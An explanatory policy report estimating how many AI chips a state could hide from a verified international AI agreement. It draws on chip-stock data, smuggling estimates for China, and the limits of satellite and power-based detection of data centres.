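# How much AI compute could a state hide from a verified international agreement?

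## What exactly is being estimated?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could cap the size of the models that states may train, or allow large training projects only under supervision. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements, which rely largely on states declaring the specialised chips needed for large AI models and inspectors monitoring how the declared chips are used. A government that wanted to break the agreement secretly would leave some of its chips undeclared. Before signing, other governments would want to know how many chips it could hide and how large a model it could train with them.

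*Declared compute* means AI chips that a state has reported and opened to monitoring under an agreement. The *hidden stock* is every AI chip that the state holds but has not declared, whether it is running in a secret data centre or in storage. A *covert project* is a secret state effort to develop AI in breach of the agreement, including its chips, sites and staff.

### Why chips are the thing to count

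To train a model, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the output fits a large body of data. This takes data, algorithms, skilled people and a great deal of computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy and carry across a border unnoticed, whereas compute comes from physical objects. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, based a verification scheme on this difference. The largest training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and an installation of that kind leaves a physical and logistical trail. An outside observer can learn much less from the software, because harmful and harmless models train on the same machines and differ at most in code and data. After training, the owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so an inspector who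 arrives late has little left to control.

Chips also come from few places. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide, as of 2023, that could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, the range suited to efficient training. Even fewer companies supply the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them.

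Counting chips is useful only if dangerous models continue to need many of them, and Shavit treated whether they will as an open question. If algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of compute yields) rises far enough, a stock of chips too small to notice will be enough to develop a dangerous model.

### From chips to training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. According to Shavit, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Google's PaLM took 2.56 × 10^24. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a computer performs these operations.

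Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and other public evidence. Its *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives both unit counts and H100e totals. Dividing the totals by the counts gives about 0.32 H100e for an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and about 1.3 for AMD's MI300X. Huawei's Ascend 910B comes to about 0.35 and its successor, the 910C, to about 0.77. A report of 100,000 smuggled or hidden chips is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the model.

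An H100e count measures raw arithmetic and leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter a good deal for running a finished model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that gains in running models can be much larger than FLOP/s suggests. The count is a fair guide to what a hidden stock of chips could train, but it may understate how many copies of the trained model those chips could run.

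No real training run reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips spend part of their time idle until data arrive from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run does achieve is its utilisation, and 40 percent is a reasonable working figure for a large run. Shavit assumed full utilisation, which is the cautious choice for an inspector since it overstates what a cheating state could do. With 40 percent, the conversion is:

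training compute = chips (in H100e) × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × seconds

Running 100,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) delivers 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly a thousand times the training compute of GPT-3, and it falls within the range of ceilings, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, that Koopmanschap and Barten found in draft agreements.

The terms in the formula are multiplied together, so a tenth of the chips can do the same work in ten times the time. Most of the dispute is about the number of hidden chips, on which two informed people may disagree tenfold. By comparison, changing utilisation from 40 percent to 30 or 50 percent changes the answer by a quarter.

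### How many chips there are

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world stock at 20.2 million chips, based on Epoch AI's published records of chip ownership, which run to the last quarter of 2025. They write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100e, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total.

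The stock has grown substantially since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's finding that, as of July 2026, the sixty or so largest data centres represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world stock of about 44 million H100e, which may be too high because the sixty include sites still under construction. As a check, Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at that rate, it rose from 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by mid-2026, and will reach about 50 million by the end of the year. Fifty million H100e is a reasonable round estimate for late 2026, but it could easily be off by ten million.

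AI compute is very unevenly distributed, so two governments that hid the same share of their chips could end up with very different hidden stocks. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If the world stock were 50 million H100e, hiding 1 percent of the national share would leave the United States with about 360,000 hidden H100e and China with about 50,000.

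These totals are estimates, because Epoch AI has exact sales figures for only a minority of chip types and periods. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024, its central estimate is 12,500 units, with a range from 6,250 to 25,000, and the data includes a note that such ranges should not be taken too literally. Public estimates this uncertain could not reveal that a few percent of a country's chips were missing, though inspectors with access to factory records could do better.

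### Stock, cluster and run

"Hidden compute" can mean three quantities. The hidden stock is the number of undeclared chips, wherever they are. The largest hidden cluster consists of the chips at a single secret site that are wired together closely enough to work on one model. The largest secret training run is measured by its total arithmetic, in FLOP, which depends on time and utilisation as well as the number of chips.

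These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a state has a hidden stock of 200,000 H100e. If all the chips are in one building, they can complete a run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If they are split among twenty buildings of 10,000 each, the largest cluster is 10,000 H100e and the largest run in the same period is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth as much, unless the state can spread one run across distant sites. A longer run would recover some of the difference. In 1,000 days, one of the twenty buildings could complete about half as much as the undivided stock could in 100.

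The hidden stock also does not limit the size of the secret run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared activity into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that all activity in known data centres is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A state that deceived inspectors about activity in a declared data centre could carry out a secret run with no hidden chips.

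Koopmanschap and Barten's own upper bound shows how easily a stock of chips can be confused with a single cluster. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known firms. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster.

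No cluster can exceed the stock it draws on, so the step is sound, but the bound is very loose. A million H100e on one site would have been more than three times the largest data centre that Epoch AI had on record in June 2025, at 300,000. The million also reflects what outside researchers do not know, and most of those chips presumably belong to firms with nothing to hide. The bound may still be too low, because the 20.2 million would not include chips that a state had made in secret.

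### What it means to escape

Estimates also depend on what counts as escaping detection. Under the strictest standard for the hiding state, nobody suspects anything. A looser standard allows suspicion without proof. For example, a foreign intelligence service might notice that a batch of chips has disappeared from the sales records, but not know where the chips went or whether anyone is using them. The loosest standard requires only that no unambiguous evidence of a violation exists. Rival governments may have identified the building and be privately certain of its purpose, yet have no evidence that would convince a neutral state. The hiding state could offer an innocent explanation because, as Shavit points out, the same chips are also used for work such as climate modelling.

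A state could hide more compute under a looser standard for what counts as hidden. A project with 100,000 H100e might be unlikely to avoid suspicion for several years but still have a fair chance of leaving no unambiguous evidence in that time. Estimates that use different standards can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

Which standard matters depends on the state and on the treaty. Shavit had in mind a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and suspicion alone might deter such a government. A government that cared only about avoiding sanctions could tolerate a great deal of suspicion. The text of an agreement can narrow the difference. Shavit would treat a refusal to undergo verification as a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. Under such a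 rule, suspicion of a particular site leads to a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice at another party's request, and the suspected state must either allow it or violate the treaty. The rule helps much less when the suspicion doesn't concern a particular site.

### Where a covert project leaves traces

Evidence of a hidden project could reach other governments through four channels. The first is chip supply. Factory, customs and sales records show roughly how many chips exist, and a shortfall in what states declare points to diversion, the movement of chips out of the recorded supply chain and into a hidden stock. The second is energy. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and that power needs a source and leaves the building as heat. The third is construction, because satellites can see halls, substations and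 cooling plant while they are being built and afterwards. The fourth is personnel, the engineers, builders and officials who must know part of the secret and may talk, defect or noticeably disappear from their profession.

*Layered verification* means using several of these at once. Its strength depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a project had a 50% chance of evading each of the four layers, and those chances were independent, it would evade all four one time in sixteen. But a state that put its chips inside an existing military base with its own power station might defeat the energy and construction channels together, making its chance of evading all four higher than one in sixteen.

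### How the question arose

In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, and the chip's owner keeps a record of every training run. An international register tracks each chip from the factory to its final owner. Inspectors pick chips from the register at random and check their fingerprints against the training records. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. About 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

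Randomly sampling chips from a register cannot find those missing from it. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and no government may be able to locate some of them. Together with consumer hardware, these chips set what Shavit called "an implicit lower bound" on the size of training run that the scheme could detect. Estimating how much compute a state could hide largely means estimating that bound for a determined government.

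The reports that followed mostly added methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues, and a 2025 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that lists up to a hundred separate measures. Seven of the proposals include a register of chip locations, six include satellite surveillance, five include power monitoring and five include whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification against the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three of these layers consist of devices in or around the chips. They rate the effectiveness of the other three (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) as "unclear".

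Koopmanschap and Barten complain that this literature does not assess where verification stops working as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. A few authors have estimated the hidden amount itself, and their estimates differ. Such estimates are scarce partly because the evidence is limited. Researchers can measure a method's detection limit, the smallest facility it finds reliably, by testing it on data centres they already know about, but they have to rely on judgement to estimate how well it would work against a site that a government had designed to defeat it.

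## How many chips could a state divert?

A state could build up a hidden stock of chips both before and after an agreement takes effect. Beforehand, nobody requires it to account for its chips, so it can set aside chips it bought lawfully, buy more through intermediaries or take them from its own factories, and then leave them all out of its first declaration. Once the agreement is in force, inspectors watch the supply chain, and the state has to get new chips past them.

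Koopmanschap and Barten show that if inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because nothing can join the hidden stock later. This makes the first declaration very important. Its date matters too, because most AI chips are new. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips from the previous two years make up 84 percent of it, so a state that began putting chips aside only two years before signing would have missed few chips by starting so late.

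No agreement of this kind is in force, so nobody has observed diversion under one. The nearest evidence is the smuggling of chips into China in breach of American export controls. Direct estimates of treaty diversion, such as the one by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, have to start from the smuggling record or from judgement.

### The smuggling record

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold. It tightened the rule a year later, and in April 2025 it required a licence to export even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply. These restrictions increased the incentive to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world stock at the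 time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

The estimate combines evidence of chips being diverted from the legitimate supply chain with evidence of chips being resold inside China. Almost every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

For the first stream, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of the compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about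 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth of servers did, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total arrived.

Epoch AI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and tallies the results. Epoch AI first discounted the allegations, assuming, for example, that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro hardware went to China and that reports in general are about 80 percent accurate. To account for cases that nobody has noticed, it then divided by the share of diversion that comes to light. It set this share at 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent (a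 note to the same report gives 10 to 60), drawing on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud.

This correction largely determines the answer, and nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The diversion stream's median of 530,000 H100e assumes a rate of 25 percent, which implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversion remains after the discounts. With the same evidence, a rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million H100e, and a rate of 80 percent would give about 165,000.

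Epoch AI bases its estimate of the resale stream on the Chinese grey market, where selling export-controlled chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors there in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up because it assumes that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

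Epoch AI averages random draws from the two streams and gives more weight to diversion, because the indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two streams are independent. Several brokers appear in both streams, and the Supermicro servers may include some that reporters saw on sale in China, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

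Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or journalists. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of price to compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Trading partners' records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap isn't proof. But a gap of that size on a single route is consistent with a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e.

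Documents that name individual chips show far less diversion. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map three diversion pathways. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. In the second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third pathway is opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The first two pathways total about $15 million, well under 1 percent of the value in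 the Supermicro case. Kondi considers the findings almost certainly an undercount, because they cover a short period of government records and only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

### Earlier estimates and a forecast that was too low

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, took that figure as given, simulated 2025 separately, and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

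Epoch AI's total in H100e is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, mostly because it assumes a more powerful mix of smuggled chips. Its cumulative chip count is only about 23 percent higher, but it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

The three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and the CNAS model inspired the resale half of Epoch AI's model. The estimates also depend heavily on a few cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when news of the Supermicro charges broke.

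An older forecast shows how wrong informed judgement can be. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated how many controlled chips could reach China in 2025 if Chinese actors aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new countermeasures. Their overall estimate was 5,500, at a time when they believed smugglers were moving only hundreds of chips a year. They estimated about 1,500 if many shell companies placed small orders with distributors, and about 14,000 if a few genuine cloud companies acted as fronts and bought in bulk from Nvidia or server makers.

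| Estimate | Year | Chips smuggled | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast | 2025 | 5,500 (150–200,000) | not given |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

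The ranges are 90 percent intervals, except the one in the 2023 forecast, which is a 95 percent interval. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure into H100e.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about fifty times Grunewald and Aird's forecast, and even ChinaTalk's lower figure is above the top of the forecast's interval. Grunewald and Aird were broadly right about how chips would be smuggled. They expected bulk purchases through fronts to move more chips than small orders, and the two largest alleged cases both involve bulk purchases through an intermediary. Their production estimate was also close. They equated 200,000 chips with about 4 percent of output, which implies 5 million chips, and Nvidia sold about 4.5 million in 2025. But they underestimated the share that would leak. They had lowered their estimate partly because they thought large-scale smuggling is generally harder in practice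 than it looks from a distance. That intuition was badly wrong in this case, and anyone who expects a covert project to fail because large secret operations are difficult is relying on a similar one.

### What China holds

To judge how many chips a state has left out of its declaration, other governments need an estimate of its total. ChinaTalk added up the four sources in the table below and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, with an interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article independently reached nearly the same number by estimating demand, meaning what Chinese companies need to train and run their models.

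| Source of compute | H100e | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The headline figure measures the compute that Chinese companies can use, but only about 1.8 million H100e of it is in China. The rest is in data centres elsewhere, mostly in Southeast Asia, and other governments would be responsible for declaring it under an agreement.

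Epoch AI's figures also give about 1.8 million H100e inside China, with 1.12 million acquired through official channels and 660,000 smuggled. But ChinaTalk's total includes about 200,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. Epoch AI tracks only Huawei among the Chinese designers, so its world total of 20.2 million H100e omits those chips. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

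Many of these chips are weak. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally provide only as much compute as about 224,000 H100s.

The total for 2026 will be larger, but how much larger depends on US policy as well as Chinese chip production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the US decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. According to Forkast, the United States has reviewed licences case by case since January 2026, under conditions that include caps on shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) found that H200 shipments had stalled. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described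 US policy as still undecided between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

Legal imports leave the best records, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. A government could understate its smuggled and domestically made chips by much more. Suppose China had 660,000 smuggled H100e at the end of 2025 and declared 400,000. A foreign government whose own interval began at 290,000 would have no statistical reason to object, and China would keep 260,000 undeclared. It could do the same with chips from its own factories, for which ChinaTalk's interval is more than 500,000 H100e wide. Outside accounting alone therefore could not have ruled out a hidden Chinese stock of a few hundred thousand H100e, though intelligence services may have had better figures.

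A hidden stock of 260,000 H100e would be about a seventh of the chips in China at the end of 2025, but less than 1 percent of the American stock at the end of 2026. The US government could hide that many chips within the rounding error of national totals. Most American compute belongs to a handful of listed companies, though, which would find it awkward to leave a large transfer unexplained in their accounts and to their investors.

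### The chips with no named owner

Epoch AI's ownership records provide another limit. At the end of 2025, 4.5 million H100e had no named owner in those records. Chinese buyers held 1.12 million of these, and other buyers held 3.36 million.

Most of this remainder has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI expects smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI to be the largest group of other owners. The biggest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At about one kilowatt per H100, including its share of the building's power use, that would support some 850,000 H100e, a quarter of the 3.36 million. Projects backed by foreign governments to build national computing capacity accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of them. The remainder also includes ordinary firms that run their own models and scientific institutions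 such as the US national laboratories. The 1.12 million attributed to China consists of official purchases and Huawei's chips, and has no single named owner because Epoch AI groups Chinese buyers together.

Some of the remaining 3.36 million chips are probably hidden, because most smuggled chips are probably in this group. Nvidia sold them to buyers outside China, so they aren't counted in the Chinese 1.12 million. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, they could account for as much as a fifth of the 3.36 million.

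Epoch AI traces chips to their owners using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending, without inspecting any chips. The records also don't show which country a chip is in, so an inspector who knows the owner knows whom to ask but still has to find the hardware.

The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated that category by about 1 million H100e. The error was as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the vendor delivers them, often to a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months longer. Nvidia alone is shipping about 23 million H100e in 2026, or 1.9 million a month, so more than a million H100e are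 probably in transit or awaiting installation at any moment. Outside researchers working from quarterly revenue can't tell these delays from diversion, though inspectors with serial numbers could.

### New chips under an agreement

Once an agreement is in force, the narrow supply chain helps inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored building. The parties would by default refuse any transfer outside the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, is a bottleneck in addition to the well-known ones in lithography, fabrication and memory. TSMC dominates this step, and 何 reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which allows Epoch AI to estimate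 national shares from customs records.

The same concentration lets inspectors check one stage of production against another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Inspectors with factory records could compare the memory entering packaging plants with the chips leaving them, and detect a shortfall without first having to find a missing chip.

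Diverting even a small share of AI chip production would add many chips to hidden stocks. World shipments in 2026 are probably around 30 million H100e. That total includes Nvidia's 23 million and Google's chips, which Epoch AI puts at 2 million H100e in the third quarter alone. If an agreement let production continue at that rate, diverting 0.1% of it would add 30,000 H100e a year to hidden stocks, and diverting several percent, as smugglers did in 2025, would add more than a million. If an agreement cut production, diverting the same share would yield fewer chips.

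A state with its own chip factories could also under-report their output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips (880,000 H100e) in 2026. Hiding a tenth of that would yield 88,000 H100e a year. Part of every wafer is scrap, so inspectors who did not know the true defect rate could not be sure how many working chips a plant had made. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today, because plants of the necessary size and complexity are too hard to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years.

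Memory limits what China can do this way. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory and suit some tasks in running models better than others. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

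A state could also stockpile chip parts, which a count of finished chips would miss. Huawei accumulated foreign processor wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025, some of it smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining memory could support about 430,000 more Ascend 910C chips in 2026, or 330,000 H100e. A hidden stock of memory could therefore support as much compute as many of the smuggling estimates. The first declaration would have to cover wafers and memory too, and inspectors would need to watch packaging plants for chips assembled from old parts. Huawei has probably used up most of its reserve, but a government that expected an agreement could build its own.

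### How long hidden chips last

A hidden stock shrinks unless the state can replenish it. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years. If a state lost between a sixth and a third of its hidden chips each year, a stock of 100,000 H100e would fall to between 30,000 and 58,000 after three years. Losses would probably start more slowly, because most of the chips would be new, and chips in storage wear less than chips in use. A state with no replacements would also keep running old hardware that a company would retire. But repairs would be harder than for a normal owner, because the manufacturer would not service the machines. ChinaTalk also questions whether smuggled chips are reliable enough for large clusters, and its total for China does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

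A state could also hide chips by falsely reporting them as retired. Suppose it had declared 1.8 million H100e and retired between a sixth and a third of them each year. If one in ten of those retirements were false, the state would add between 30,000 and 60,000 H100e a year to its hidden stock. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the owner to hand over every retired chip, with its serial number, for destruction.

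### From smuggling to a treaty

The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to diversion under an agreement, and it could overstate or understate the danger. It may understate the danger because smugglers had to obtain chips from foreign companies that were legally required to refuse them, then carry the chips across a border. A government preparing to sign an agreement already has chips on its territory. It can order their owners to keep quiet, have its customs service falsify records, and put the chips in military buildings.

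A major power could also afford the chips, whereas the smugglers had to find customers willing to pay for them. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 100,000 H100e cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to around $3 billion.

There are also good reasons to expect diversion to be harder under a treaty. Smugglers faced weak enforcement. Grunewald and Aird wrote in 2023 that the responsible US agency's budget had barely risen in real terms since 2018, although its work had expanded to cover AI chips, and that no register recorded where chips went after their sale. The proposed agreements would create such registers and put inspectors in chip factories. The main supplier countries would also be looking for missing chips as parties to the agreement, whereas several of them had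 previously been transit points for chips traded in violation of another country's law.

A smuggling deal could also succeed even if it was exposed after the chips had arrived and the buyer had paid, but a state under a treaty has to keep its secret for as long as the project runs. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because a single arrest can reveal years of earlier transactions. The public allegations it lists, taken at face value, add up to more than two-fifths of its median estimate for all smuggling. Under an agreement, each well-founded case would be evidence of a violation, even if the chips had arrived long before.

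Finally, the smuggled chips are scattered across China. Dozens of vendors sold them, often a few hundred at a time, to companies, universities and brokers. The New York Times considered a single order of 2,000 chips newsworthy. To use 100,000 of them for one model, a government would have to collect them from owners who were using them for something else, then install them in buildings with enough power and cooling.

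## How large a data centre could escape satellites and power monitoring?

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, and a power company can measure its load, but both are harder to detect at smaller sites. Detection of undisguised sites starts to fail as they shrink to about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run 5,000 to 10,000 H100s. A government hiding a data centre would disguise it, and no published test shows how large a disguised site could be without being detected.

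### What each size looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what equipment a site of 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100e would need, then ask how many ordinary buildings have the same equipment. The table adds a site of 100,000 H100e, based on large data centres now in operation. All the figures assume chips of the H100's generation.

| Size of site (H100e) | Steady load | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
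|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Heavy industry, other large data centres |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | An array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

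Servers take up little room, so a data centre's cooling equipment is more likely to reveal it than its floor area. A facility of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Its 10 MW of heat usually leaves through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. An array of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to give an analyst reason to look further.

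That reason no longer applies at 1,000 H100e. Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data centre use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, the facility fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like any others of the same capacity.

A site of 100,000 H100e has many more distinctive parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists features that an analyst can identify at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, including large halls with flat, pale roofs, substations with transformers, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans more than a metre across. Its main example is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at between 200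 and 500 MW from the cooling equipment alone, so an outside analyst can judge the rough size of such a site but not count its chips.

These features are not always visible. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and in hot countries the substations may too. Some Amazon data centres that nobody was trying to hide show no clear cooling equipment.

### How well satellites find data centres

The 10 MW figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The sample had only four facilities below 10 MW, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

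Four sites are very few for setting a threshold. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might begin to work anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites it covers. A perfect score on ten sites would be statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26 percent, and on thirty sites with a rate as high as about 10 percent. They acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis, which they think shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but not that smaller sites would escape a more determined search.

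The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about satellites. It considers imagery poorly suited to finding data centres at unknown locations, even those of 50 to 100 MW and above, because the buildings may be too generic to identify. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

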